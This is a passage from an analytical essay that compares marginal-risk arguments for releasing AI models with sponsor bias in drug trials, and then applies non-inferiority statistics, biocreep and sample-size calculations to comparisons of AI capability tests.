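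The choice of comparator can change the result. If the 20% figure came from a closed model tested with its safeguards off, and attackers succeed only 5% of the time with the version they can use, releasing the new model without safeguards would add 170 attacks. The same error could affect the "capability gain" criterion in Anthropic's jailbreak severity scale.

To count as equal to a new release, an existing tool also has to stay available. A developer that justifies an open release by pointing to a closed product is comparing a permanent release with a product its owner can withdraw or repair. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off and later tighten its filters, but nobody can do that to a model that people have already downloaded.

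Timing also complicates the argument. If an equal open-weight model is likely to arrive in four months, withholding one now delays access to its capabilities by at most four months. That delay may help a great deal if defenders use it to repair their software, and very little if they don't.

### When each release excuses the next

The main objection to judging a new model against existing ones is that small increases accumulate. Suppose each new open-weight model solves 4 percentage points more of a set of dangerous tasks than the one before, and each developer truthfully reports only a minor increase. After five releases, the share of tasks solved rises from 30% to 50%, though nobody decided that a 20-point increase was acceptable. Drug regulators have a similar worry that effectiveness will decline over time if each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last. Wallace and colleagues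 warned that, under their own method, a series of releases could reach high or critical danger without any clear step change.

Weakened safeguards can spread in the same way. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, raises the concern that other companies will use Anthropic's policy change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. GovAI still thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave promises in place that it won't keep.

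One remedy is to keep the point of comparison fixed. OpenAI's High threshold for biology is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, so rivals' later releases don't change the baseline. When OpenAI decides which dangers to track, it also considers whether the harm would be new compared with existing tools, and gives 2021 as an example of a baseline. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons similarly uses a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. In the example of the five releases, a fixed baseline would show the full 20 points. But it only determines whether a model counts as dangerous, and OpenAI's competitor clause can still lower the safeguards that follow.

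The EU code may prevent the slide in another way. A reference model released after July 2025 must have completed the full risk assessment, and a model that used the "similarly safe" shortcut has skipped parts of it. On the natural reading, such a model can't be the reference for the next one, so developers couldn't chain one shortcut to another. But the code doesn't state this explicitly, and it lets developers disregard "minor increases in capabilities" that don't materially raise the risk.

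Defenders of the marginal risk standard can reply that risk does accumulate but no single developer can stop it. If OpenAI had kept gpt-oss to itself, people could still have downloaded DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3. This is the collective action problem that Anthropic cites, and it supports common rules more than sacrifice by one company. The reply is weaker when a developer's own release becomes part of the baseline that others cite, because the developer then influences the risk it treats as given.

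Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis in terms of the risks "unavoidably" posed by other AI systems. For a company, almost everything its rivals do is unavoidable, but a government can restrict several developers at once, so it has less reason to accept their models as a fixed baseline. Seven of the eight models that Anthropic said could match Fable 5's exploit demonstration came from Anthropic or OpenAI, and the US government could in principle have restricted all seven. The eighth, Kimi K2.7, came from a Chinese company and was largely outside US control, so it mattered more than the other seven for judging what an American restriction could achieve.

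## Drug trials in which the sponsor chose the comparator and the dose

Medicine has a much longer record than AI of comparisons run by interested parties. A company with a new drug often pays for the trials that compare it with a rival's drug, and can choose the rival drug, both doses and the kind of patients. Researchers have reviewed hundreds of these trials to see how such choices affect the results. Some of the best evidence concerns psychiatric drugs, because several companies sell treatments for the same illness and often test the same pairs of drugs.

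In an essay for the James Lind Library, Tom Jefferson defines sponsorship bias as the distortion of a trial's design and reporting to favour the sponsor's aims. One form is choosing a comparator that makes a new drug look better. Sponsors can be academics as well as companies, since both can want a particular result. The concern dates back to at least 1917, when Torald Sollmann, a member of the American Medical Association's drug council, warned doctors who tested products for manufacturers that they were mainly helping to establish "the commercial value of the article".

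### Antipsychotics that beat each other

Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, collected 42 reports of trials that compared second-generation antipsychotics, the newer drugs for schizophrenia, with one another. They took 30 abstracts of company-funded trials, masked the drugs' names and doses, and asked two physicians which drug each abstract favoured. The physicians judged that 27 of the 30 favoured the sponsor's drug. If each abstract were equally likely to favour either drug, a result this lopsided would occur about once in 120,000 times.

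When rival companies tested the same pair of drugs, each tended to find its own drug superior. Of 21 reports on such pairs, only three did not favour the sponsor's drug. Having the better drug might explain why one company often wins, but it can't explain results that favour both rivals.

The 90% figure measures how often the abstracts favored the sponsor's drug, not how well the drugs worked. The physicians used a six-point scale with no middle value, so an abstract that called two drugs about equal but stressed a minor advantage of the sponsor's drug counted as a win. Two trials can also reach opposite conclusions and both be right, because one drug may control symptoms better while the other causes less weight gain. Each company can design its trial to measure what its own drug does better. Heres and colleagues question the value of a trial that focuses on weight gain when doctors already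 know that the comparator causes it.

### Too much or too little of the rival drug

By the mid-1990s, studies had put the best dose of risperidone at 4 to 8 mg a day. Higher doses caused more movement problems, such as stiffness and tremor, without working better. Risperidone's manufacturer used 2 to 6 mg in its own trials, but Heres and colleagues found that competitors consistently used more, and some allowed up to 12 mg. A few trials set the minimum at 4 mg, so doctors could not go lower when a patient had side effects. *Discontinuation of treatment of schizophrenic patients is driven by poor symptom response* describes a 28-week trial in which patients took either 10 to 20 mg of olanzapine or 4 to 12 mg of risperidone.

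*Antipsychotic dose and efficacy for acute schizophrenia spectrum disorders*, a 2026 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many trials), finds that the benefit of antipsychotics levels off at the equivalent of 3 to 5 mg of risperidone a day. Most doses in that 4 to 12 mg risperidone range could therefore add side effects but little or no benefit.

A dose can also be too low. In several trials, patients on clozapine took less than 400 mg a day on average, although 600 or 900 mg had worked well in people whom other drugs had not helped. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* pooled 78 studies and found clozapine more effective than risperidone at doses above 400 mg. A company could have hidden this advantage by keeping clozapine below that dose. Heres and colleagues also criticised trials that capped olanzapine at 15 mg, because they considered 20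 mg the most effective dose. That criticism now looks weaker because, in the 2026 analysis, most antipsychotics reached nearly their full effect in the low to middle part of the recommended range.

The speed of dose increases also affects the comparison. Doctors have to raise the dose of risperidone and clozapine gradually, but olanzapine doesn't need this. If a drug takes two weeks to reach its full dose in a six-week trial, patients have only four weeks to benefit from that dose. Raising the dose faster can cause more side effects. Fixing both doses in advance avoids the choice but prevents doctors from adjusting treatment as they would in ordinary practice.

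The same problem affects comparisons between newer and older antipsychotics. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer guide to medicines, describes a December 2000 review in the *British Medical Journal* in which British physicians pooled 52 trials with 12,649 patients. They found that the dose of the older drug could explain why the trials disagreed. When patients took no more than 12 mg of haloperidol a day, or an equivalent dose of another older drug, the newer drugs worked no better and were no easier to tolerate overall, though they still caused fewer movement problems. Some of the newer drugs' apparent superiority may therefore have come from giving patients too much of the older ones.

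A larger analysis did not confirm this. *Second-generation versus first-generation antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia* (Leucht, Corves and colleagues, 2009) pooled 150 double-blind trials, in which neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which drug. Four of the nine newer drugs worked better than the older ones. The comparator's dose had no clear effect on the results, and the few significant differences between trials with high and low comparator doses were not all in the same direction.

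But Leucht and colleagues' comparison was a weak test of whether a properly dosed older drug would have done as well. Haloperidol was the comparator in 95 of the trials, and patients took 7.5 mg or less in only 12 trials. *Positive and Negative Symptoms Changes in Schizophrenia Patients on Antipsychotic Treatment*, another 2026 meta-analysis, found that in studies designed to find the best dose, haloperidol worked best at about 7.5 mg for symptoms such as hallucinations and about 6 mg for symptoms such as social withdrawal. If those figures are right, Leucht and colleagues were mostly comparing high doses of haloperidol with even higher ones.

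Trials of arthritis drugs show a similar pattern. *A study of manufacturer-supported trials of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* (1994) covers 56 manufacturer-linked trials. The manufacturer's drug was superior in 16 and comparable in the other 40. When the doses were unequal, the manufacturer's drug usually had the higher one. A higher dose tends to relieve more pain but also to cause more side effects, yet of the 22 trials in which one drug was described as less toxic, 19 favoured the manufacturer's drug. The trial data supported the claim of lower toxicity in only 12 of the 22. The researchers found too few independent trials for a comparison.

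The dose that helps a sponsor depends on what the sponsor wants to prove. Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, was supposed to be easier on the stomach than older painkillers. *Randomized controlled trials of COX-2 inhibitors* measures doses in multiples of each drug's standard daily dose. In rofecoxib trials, the median was one standard daily dose of rofecoxib and two of the older painkiller. The higher dose should help the older drug on pain relief but make it look harder on the stomach, which would suit a company selling safety. In trials of celecoxib, a similar drug, the median was two for both celecoxib and its comparator. Standard doses of different drugs are not always equally strong, so these figures are only a rough guide to whether the comparisons were fair.

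### Comparators that could hardly win

A sponsor can also choose a comparator that is unlikely to work. Fluconazole is a Pfizer drug for fungal infections, which are dangerous for cancer patients whose treatment has left them with few white blood cells. The older treatment was amphotericin B. Johansen and Gøtzsche, in *A meta-analysis that wasn't because of inappropriate trial design and reporting*, set out to pool the trials comparing the two drugs. Three of the trials, with 44% of the 2,919 patients, also had a group that took nystatin, which doctors recognised as ineffective for these patients. The trial reports combined the nystatin and amphotericin B results into one comparison group.

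Suppose 10% of patients on fluconazole, 10% on amphotericin B and 30% on nystatin get an infection. If the amphotericin B and nystatin groups are the same size, their combined rate is 20%. Fluconazole then seems to halve the risk, although it works no better than amphotericin B.

The full account, *Problems in the design and reporting of trials of antifungal agents* (1999), adds that 79% of the patients assigned to amphotericin B took it by mouth, although the body absorbs it poorly that way. A reader who knew only the drug's name would not realise how weak the comparison was. The paper recommends that companies provide essential details of their trials and that investigators keep copies of their data.

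*Flaws in design, analysis and interpretation of Pfizer's antifungal trials of voriconazole* (Jørgensen, Johansen and Gøtzsche, 2006) reports similar problems in two important trials of another Pfizer antifungal. One trial was meant to show that voriconazole was no worse than a form of amphotericin B, but voriconazole was significantly worse.

Even a placebo can be a contested comparator. Jefferson objects that in trials of Merck's vaccine Gardasil, the "placebo" contained the vaccine's aluminium adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response. Because both groups receive the adjuvant, such a trial measures what the rest of the vaccine adds and can't detect the adjuvant's side effects. A trial with a different comparator would be needed to find out whether the adjuvant is harmful.

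These cases could be exceptions, but *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) found more broadly that companies sponsoring trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics tend to test their drugs against weaker competitors.

### Patients and reporting

The choice of patients can bias a trial against an established drug. Risperidone had been in use for more than five years when trials began comparing several newer antipsychotics with it. Some patients in those trials had probably already taken risperidone without success, but Heres and colleagues found that researchers seldom reported whether they had excluded such patients.

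Suppose a new drug and risperidone each help 60% of patients who have tried neither. A trial puts 100 patients on each drug. In each group, 30 patients have already failed to improve on risperidone, and the other 70 have tried neither drug. If the new drug helps 40% of those 30 and risperidone helps 10%, the totals are 54 patients for the new drug and 45 for risperidone. The new drug comes out nine percentage points ahead, although a doctor would have no reason to prefer it for a patient who has tried neither.

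The severity of the illness can matter as much. Oostrom recounts a dispute over St John's wort, a herbal remedy that a 1996 analysis found better than a placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, backed a later trial that found the herb ineffective for major depression. The trial's researchers complained that earlier studies had used doses of the standard antidepressant that were too low. Critics replied that the patients in the new trial were so depressed that even the herb's strongest advocates would not have expected it to help them. Both results could be right for the patients studied.

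After a trial ends, its authors can choose what to emphasise. Many patients drop out of antipsychotic trials, and one way to include them is to carry forward their last recorded score. If that analysis shows no difference between the drugs, the authors can highlight an analysis of only the patients who stayed. Heres and colleagues also found reports that described the advantages of the sponsor's drug in detail but mentioned unfavourable results in one sentence at the end, or left them out. Several conference posters about a single trial, each with a different first author, can look like several independent trials.

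Some problems don't show up in the published report. Roche described a 2010 trial of its flu drug Tamiflu as double-blind, but Jefferson and colleagues found from manufacturing certificates that the Tamiflu and placebo capsules had caps of different colours. Jefferson can't say whether this was a simple mistake, but it could still matter, because people who guess which treatment a patient received may judge the result differently. Leucht and colleagues found that trials without full blinding systematically favoured the newer antipsychotics, and they left those trials out of their main analysis.

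### The same two drugs with different funders

A company's drug may do better in the company's trials than other drugs do in independent trials because of bias, because the drug is better, or because the company picked a weaker rival. Oostrom accounted for the last two possibilities by comparing trials that tested the same two drugs but had different funders.

Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the only funder of 14 trials that compared it with Prozac, another antidepressant. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, but in only one of the three with other funding. All 17 trials were double-blind and used the same standard outcomes. If Effexor were simply the better drug, it should have done about as well whoever funded the trial.

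Oostrom repeated this comparison across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. In trials of paroxetine that involved its manufacturer, 47% of patients on the drug improved substantially, compared with 31% on a placebo, an advantage of 16 percentage points. In trials without the manufacturer, the figures were 25% and 23%, an advantage of 2 points. The 14-point difference between these advantages is the estimated effect of sponsorship for paroxetine compared with placebo.

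To combine all the pairs, Oostrom used a regression that can be written in simplified form as

y = α + β × Sponsor + G + controls + error

Here y is how much better a drug did than the placebo, or than the least effective treatment if there was no placebo. "Sponsor" is 1 if the drug's manufacturer or marketer was involved and 0 if not. G is a separate constant for each drug in each pair, so paroxetine has one constant against a placebo and another against Effexor. These constants account for any real difference between the drugs, so the estimate of β, the effect of sponsorship, comes only from comparing trials of the same pair that were funded differently.

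The table gives the results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the drugs' results vary. The last column shows how much better the average treatment did than the placebo or the weakest drug.

| Trials compared | Effect of sponsorship | 95% margin of error | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All published trials | 0.17 | ± 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Antidepressants | 0.22 | ± 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Antipsychotics | 0.09 | ± 0.12 | 0.31 |
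| Pairs with at least one unsponsored trial | 0.16 | ± 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Pairs with only industry-funded trials | 0.25 | ± 0.21 | 0.30 |
| All trials, weighted by number of patients | 0.10 | ± 0.08 | 0.30 |

Overall, the effect of sponsorship was about half the size of the average advantage. Sponsorship also raised a drug's chance of being the most effective in its trial by 28 percentage points, from a base of 39%. The effect was smaller when Oostrom gave more weight to larger trials, so small trials probably account for much of it.

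The result for antipsychotics alone could be due to chance, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the pattern that Heres and colleagues found. Leucht and colleagues, who compared newer antipsychotics with older ones, found no consistent effect of sponsorship, possibly because companies had much less at stake in the older drugs. If so, the effect should be largest when two companies each test the same pair of drugs and want opposite results. Oostrom's estimates fit that idea, though their margins of error overlap widely.

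This design is stronger than a simple comparison of company and independent trials, but the funders were not assigned at random. Within a pair, sponsored trials took place about four years earlier on average. A drug may look unusually good in the trials that lead to its approval and then do less well later, regardless of who funds the trials. When Oostrom adjusted for the time since approval, the estimate fell from 0.17 to 0.14, which suggests that timing explains only a small part of the effect.

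### Unpublished trials and preregistration

Heres and colleagues suspected that doses and patient selection contributed to the effect of sponsorship, but Oostrom found almost the same effect when comparing only trials that used the same dose. The doses, the length and size of the trials, and the patients' age, sex, severity of illness and dropout rate together predicted only about 4% of the effect.

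That doesn't rule out bias from dosing. The 95% confidence interval runs from −38% to 45%, and Oostrom had no measure of how quickly doctors raised doses or which drugs patients had already tried. Most of the trials also tested antidepressants, while the complaints were about risperidone and clozapine, which are antipsychotics. And because the method compares trials of the same pair of drugs, it doesn't measure any advantage a company gains by choosing a weak comparator.

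Selective publication explained much more. The better a sponsored drug did, the more likely its trial was to be published, whereas for unsponsored drugs the link was weak and could have been due to chance. This could make each drug appear to win in its own manufacturer's trials even if all the doses were fair. Suppose two drugs are equally good and each manufacturer runs four trials comparing them. On average, each manufacturer's drug wins two and loses two. If both manufacturers publish only their wins, a reader will find four trials, all favouring the sponsor's drug.

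Nobody knows how many trials are missing. Oostrom found results for only 23% of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, or about one in four. Adding the 77 unpublished trials with available results reduced the effect of sponsorship by 20%. If each of those 77 represented four trials, the reduction would be about 50%. If there were four trials for every one in the entire sample, it would be about 90%. The last two figures are rough because they assume that the missing trials resemble the unpublished ones researchers have found.

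Preregistration makes missing trials easier to notice. Researchers enter a trial in a public register before they enrol patients, often with the outcomes they plan to measure. In 2005 a group of leading medical journals began to require this for publication. Oostrom estimates that the effect of sponsorship was 0.22 standard deviations in trials published up to 2005 and 0.07 in later ones. The estimate was 0.19 for unregistered trials and zero for registered ones, but this difference is less certain because only 12% of the sample was registered.

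Registration may not fully explain the fall. Attitudes to openness were changing at the same time, and a US law passed in 2007 required researchers to report the results of many trials. Registration also doesn't guarantee publication, as the missing antidepressant trials show. It doesn't make a comparison fair either, because a company can register a trial that gives an excessive dose of its rival's drug and then report the result honestly.

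The distortion could affect which drugs patients get. Oostrom calculates that without the effect of sponsorship, 70% of the drugs in the sample would have won US approval instead of 77%, or two fewer drugs. The calculation assumes that better reported results cause approvals and that regulators don't already discount company trials.

### Better drugs and better-run trials

Sponsors succeed partly because they test drugs they expect to do well, since a trial can cost tens of millions of dollars. Oostrom confirms that industry funds trials of more effective drugs than governments and universities do. A simple count of how often sponsors win therefore exaggerates the bias. But the choice of drugs can't explain why the same drug does better against the same rival when its manufacturer pays for the trial.

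Heres and colleagues say that company trials often surpass independent ones in quality, and praise their central randomisation, regular audits and careful data handling. The nine trials in their collection without company funding had between 9 and 113 patients per group, and some independent trials were too small to detect a real difference. Better methods could help a company detect a genuine advantage, but they should also help it detect a disadvantage. They don't make up for a poor comparison. A carefully run trial against too high a dose of risperidone gives a reliable result for that dose, but it doesn't show how the drugs compare when doctors use both properly.

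Independent funding does not guarantee equivalent doses either. CATIE, a large US government-funded trial of antipsychotics, found olanzapine relatively effective, and some critics attributed this to its higher dose. According to MDedge's *CATIE's surprises*, patients typically took 20.1 mg of olanzapine, which doctors generally consider equivalent to 160 mg of ziprasidone. Patients on ziprasidone typically took 112.8 mg, about 30% less. Differences like this can arise without a commercial motive, so a reader needs to check the doses whoever funded the trial.

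Heres and colleagues stress that most of the problems they found were subtle, that they saw no attempt to mislead, and that they could not prove that any of the problems had changed a result. Proof would require repeating a trial without the suspected flaw. For future trials, they suggest that the sponsor ask the rival's manufacturer to recommend a dose and a schedule for increasing it, since that company knows its own drug best. Independent experts could do this instead, if the trial report names them, and regulators could check the plan before the trial starts.

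## What a drug trial must do to show that two treatments are equally good

A trial can use fair doses, have no commercial sponsor and still lead to a false claim of equality. The usual mistake is to conclude that two drugs are equally good because the trial found no difference between them. Small or careless trials are the most likely to find no difference, so this reasoning makes equality easier to claim when the evidence is weak. Drug regulators instead require a company to state in advance how much worse its drug could be and still be acceptable, and then to show that the real shortfall is smaller than that.

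### Why finding no difference proves little

Suppose 50 patients take an old drug and 30 recover (60%), while another 50 take a new drug and 25 recover (50%). The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fits the data, runs from 9 points in the new drug's favour to 29 points in the old drug's favour. That range includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant, but the range also includes a 25-point disadvantage for the new drug. With 1,000 patients in each group and the same percentages, the range would narrow to between 6 and 14 points in the old drug's favour, which would be evidence that the old drug is better.

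Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* that a conventional significance test can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it. No standard test can show that a difference is exactly zero. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* recommends asking instead whether any difference is too small to matter in practice.

A statistically significant difference can also be too small to matter. Before testing how harnesses affect safety scores, Gringras decided that a change of up to 2 points either way would count as negligible. The ReAct harness lowered the scores by 0.8 points on average. The large number of responses made that change statistically significant, but it was small enough for the scores to count as equivalent.

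### Non-inferiority, equivalence and the margin

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out the usual method in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016). Let C be the benefit of the established drug, T the benefit of the new one and M the non-inferiority margin. The trial starts from the assumption that the new drug is unacceptably worse and tries to disprove it:

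- Starting assumption: C − T ≥ M
- What the company wants to show: C − T < M

The new drug passes if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the old drug's recovery rate minus the new drug's is below the allowed margin. Suppose the margin is 10 percentage points, each group has 1,000 patients, and 60% recover on the old drug and 58% on the new one. The interval runs from about −2 to 6 points, so the new drug passes because 6 is below 10.

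A new drug can pass a non-inferiority trial even when the trial shows it is worse than the old one. Suppose 60% of 2,000 patients recover on the old drug and 55% of 2,000 on the new one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 8 points in the old drug's favour. The new drug still passes because the whole interval is below the margin of 10 points. This is one reason the FDA warns that a successful non-inferiority trial rarely justifies calling two drugs "equivalent" or "similar".

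An equivalence trial has to rule out important differences in both directions. Companies run such trials for biosimilars, near-copies of biological medicines that should be neither weaker nor stronger than the original. *Equivalence Tests* describes a common procedure that uses two one-sided tests. One must rule out that the new drug is worse by the margin or more, and the other must rule out that it is better by the margin or more. If each test allows a 5% chance of error, this amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the two margins. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is stricter in its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025). It calls for a 95% interval, which allows each test only a 2.5% chance of error.

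Claims that two AI models are equal also come in these two forms. Arguing that a restriction is pointless because a rival model is just as dangerous requires showing only that the rival is not much weaker, while ranking two models as equal requires showing equivalence.

The hardest part is choosing the margin. The FDA begins with the established drug's whole advantage over a placebo, because a new drug that falls short by that much may be no better than a placebo. It then usually picks a smaller margin, the largest loss of effectiveness that doctors could accept.

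When the FDA reviewed reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack, it compared the drug with streptokinase, the established treatment. Earlier trials suggested that streptokinase lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, with 2.1 as the cautious estimate. The FDA wanted reteplase to keep at least half of the cautious estimate, so it set the margin, the increase in death rate over streptokinase that the trial had to rule out, at 1.05 points. Reteplase met this standard, and the FDA approved it. With a 10-point margin, a drug with no effect would almost certainly have passed a large enough trial.

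Antibiotic trials commonly use a margin of 10 to 15 points because antibiotics are usually far better than no treatment. A reasonable margin for an AI test likewise depends on the gap in scores between models that really differ. On SWE-bench Pro, less than 5 points separated the six leading models in the standard harness, so with a margin of 10 points and enough tasks, all six would pass as "no worse" than the best.

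The EMA objects to choosing a non-inferiority margin just so that a trial of affordable size can meet it. If the trial can't rule out an important difference, the company should admit that it can't show what it set out to. The agency also rejects the argument that a large loss of efficacy is acceptable when a drug is very effective, since patients would still feel that loss. It strongly discourages setting a margin after the results are in, and it rarely accepts a failed attempt to show superiority as evidence of non-inferiority.

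The two regulators differ on whether a drug's other advantages justify a wider margin. The FDA allows one if, for example, the new drug has fewer serious side effects. The EMA's draft would not let a company widen the margin in advance for expected benefits. The company would have to demonstrate them in the trial, and regulators would then weigh them against any loss of effectiveness. The EMA's approach is safer when the expected benefit may never appear. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, gives the example of dissolving stents, which were supposed to cause fewer late blood clots than ordinary stents but may have performed worse.

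### When a trial can't tell good drugs from bad ones

Two unequal drugs can also look equal when the trial lacks assay sensitivity, the ability to tell them apart. ICH E10, an international guideline from 2000 that the FDA adopted, points out that two drugs will look similar if neither works in the trial. They will also look similar if the patients would have recovered anyway.

Malaria is an example of the second problem. Mo, Lim and colleagues (2020) note in *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* that adults in areas where malaria is common often clear the infection without treatment. A trial in those adults can make an ineffective medicine look excellent, even though it would fail to cure many children.

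A trial meant to show that one drug is better will usually fail if it lacks assay sensitivity, the ability to detect a real difference between treatments, so the company has a reason to prevent this. In a non-inferiority trial, the same flaw can produce a false success, because vague diagnoses, missed doses and poor measurements can all make the drugs look more alike. *Through the looking glass* observes that a trial that finds one drug superior has shown that it can detect a difference, while a non-inferiority trial has no such internal check.

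Researchers can add such a check by giving a third group a placebo. If the established drug beats the placebo by about as much as it did in earlier trials, the trial was able to detect a real effect. But giving a placebo is usually unethical when patients could die or suffer lasting harm without treatment. A placebo is easier to justify in trials for depression and anxiety, and it is especially useful there because even well-run trials often fail to distinguish effective drugs from a placebo.

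Without a placebo group, researchers must assume that the established drug works as well in the new trial as it did in the old ones, which is called the constancy assumption. This can fail as medicine improves. In an example based on the FDA's figures, 80% of patients on a placebo and 60% on the established drug once had a bad outcome, a benefit of 20 points. Better general care has since reduced those rates to 20% and 15%. The drug still prevents a quarter of bad outcomes, but its benefit is now only 5 points. A useless new drug would be 5 points worse than the established one and could easily meet a margin based on the old 20-point benefit.

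AI tests have the same weaknesses. An exploit demonstration that every model can write, like the one in the Fable 5 dispute, can't show which model is better, just as a malaria trial in adults who would recover without treatment can't show which drug is better. Evidence that a benchmark once separated strong models from weak ones also goes out of date, as it did for CyberGym. AI testers can include a model known to be much weaker at the task, which serves as a placebo group and is easier to add than one in a drug trial. If the weaker model scores almost as well as the two main models, their similar scores are little evidence that they are equally capable.

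### How small losses add up

Even sound trials can allow biocreep, the gradual loss of effectiveness when each new drug becomes the comparator for the next. Suppose a placebo cures 40% of patients and drug A cures 80%. Each later drug is 4 percentage points worse than the one before it and has to pass a trial with 1,000 patients per group and a margin of 10 percentage points.

| Drug | True cure rate | Compared with | Real shortfall in its trial | Shortfall against drug A |
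|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 76% | A | 4 points | 4 points |
| C | 72% | B | 4 points | 8 points |
| D | 68% | C | 4 points | 12 points |
| E | 64% | D | 4 points | 16 points |
| F | 60% | E | 4 points | 20 points |

Each drug has roughly an 80 to 90% chance of passing its own trial, but drug F has only half of drug A's advantage over the placebo. If every new drug were tested against drug A instead, drug C would fail about four times in five, and the later drugs would almost certainly fail.

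Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, used the margins and sizes of 174 real trials to simulate each trial 10,000 times and see how well the margins protect against such losses. If 69% of the new treatments entering trials were worse than the established ones, the median chance that a treatment declared non-inferior was really worse was 56%. The result depends heavily on that assumption, and the average chance was 36% if only half of the new treatments were worse. "Worse" includes differences too small for a patient to notice, so these figures don't measure how much harm results.

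This risk is greater for some kinds of treatment than others. The review of heart trials raises it for stents and artificial valves when manufacturers test each generation only against the previous one. *A victim of its own progress* describes the same risk in migraine prevention, where several similar drugs compete, and recommends basing margins partly on the established drug's original placebo trials. The fixed baselines of 2021 and 2023 in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies serve a similar purpose, although the concern there is that danger will rise in small steps.

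### Patients who stop or switch treatment

In almost every trial, some patients stop taking their assigned drug or switch to the other one. An intention-to-treat analysis still counts them in their original group, while a per-protocol analysis counts only patients who took the treatment as planned. Either analysis can make a worse drug look acceptable.

Suppose each group has 50 mild and 50 severe cases. The old drug cures 90% of the mild cases and 50% of the severe ones, or 70 patients in all. The new drug cures 80% and 40%, or 60 patients, so the true gap is 10 percentage points. Now suppose 20 of the severe cases on the new drug switch to the old one.

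| Analysis | Old drug | New drug | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes the assigned drug | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| Intention-to-treat | 70% | 62% | 8 points |
| Per-protocol | 70% | 65% | 5 points |

The intention-to-treat analysis counts cures from the old drug as cures from the new one. The per-protocol analysis drops 20 of the hardest cases from the new drug's group but none from the old drug's. In other trials, the per-protocol analysis can be biased against the new drug, depending on which patients leave.

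A new drug that is worse than the old one by exactly the allowed margin should pass only 2.5% of the time. Mo and colleagues report that if just 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, an intention-to-treat analysis can raise that figure to between 8 and 10%. They also simulated four successive trials in which each new treatment was 10 percentage points less effective than the one before. When 30% of patients switched, the last treatment had a 7% chance of becoming the standard of care, even though it was 40 points less effective than the original.

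Non-inferiority trials often report both analyses because they are prone to different errors, and a disagreement between them is a sign that departures from the plan affected the result. Agreement is less informative because both analyses can be biased in the same direction. Mo and colleagues describe a trial that tested whether patients with rheumatoid arthritis could safely take less medicine. In the group assigned to reduce the dose, 45 of 121 patients stayed on the full dose because their disease was poorly controlled. The trial used a generous margin of 20 points, and both analyses found the lower dose non-inferior, but both may have been biased towards that conclusion.

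The EMA's draft moves away from the routine use of per-protocol analysis. Under the draft, trials should analyse nearly all randomised patients and define their question in advance. For example, the question might be how well the drugs work when patients can add other medicines, or how well they would work if patients couldn't.

Counting an AI model's refusals as failures is like intention-to-treat analysis. Leaving out the refused tasks is like per-protocol analysis and shares its weakness, because the remaining tasks may not represent the full test.

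Patients who switch to the other drug usually make the two groups look more alike, whereas refusals can bias a comparison in either direction. Refusals lower only the guarded model's score, so the gap shrinks and may even reverse if that model is the stronger one, and widens if it is the weaker one. The closest case in Mo and colleagues' simulation is a trial in which only patients on the established drug end up on a worse treatment, which makes it easier for the new drug to pass.

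Unlike doctors, AI testers can also give both models the same tasks, see how the second model did on those the first refused, and often rerun the first model with its filters off. They still have to decide what counts as a refusal. Gringras used an AI judge to classify replies and found that searching for keywords instead would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

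### How many tasks an AI test needs

The formula for a non-inferiority trial also works for an AI test in which each task ends in success or failure. If two models are equally good and each solves a share p of the tasks, the number of separate tasks needed per model is about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / M²

The figure 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly passing a model that is worse by the full margin to 5%, and 0.842 gives an equally good model an 80% chance of passing. With p at 50% and a margin of 10 points, n is about 310. Showing equivalence takes more tasks. The result can fall outside the margin on either side, so 1.282 replaces 0.842.

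| Claim about two models near 50% | Tasks needed per model |
|---|---|
| B is at most 10 points worse than A | about 310 |
| A and B are within 10 points of each other | about 430 |
| B is at most 5 points worse than A | about 1,240 |
| A and B are within 5 points of each other | about 1,710 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of tasks needed. Many tests of dangerous capabilities are much smaller, because experts have to build and check each task. ExploitBench, for example, tests models on 41 flaws. If a test of that size records only whether a model exploits each flaw, and both models succeed about half the time, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 22 points. Even if the models tied, the 90% interval would extend 18 points either way, so no result could show by this method that they are within 10 points of each other.

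Kimi K3's score of zero out of 41 for running its own code also doesn't show that its true success rate is zero. A model that succeeded on 7% of similar flaws would still fail on all 41 about one time in twenty (0.93^41 ≈ 0.05), and a 7% success rate could matter to an attacker with many flaws to try. The 41 flaws were still enough to show that K3 was well behind the leading American models, because a small test can establish a large difference much more easily than it can establish equality.

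These calculations treat the models' results as unrelated, as if each model had faced its own set of tasks. Giving both models the same tasks usually makes the comparison more precise, because both tend to solve the easy ones and fail the hard ones. What matters then is d, the share of tasks that one model solves and the other doesn't. When the two scores are about equal, the 95% margin of error on the difference is roughly

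1.96 × √(d / n)

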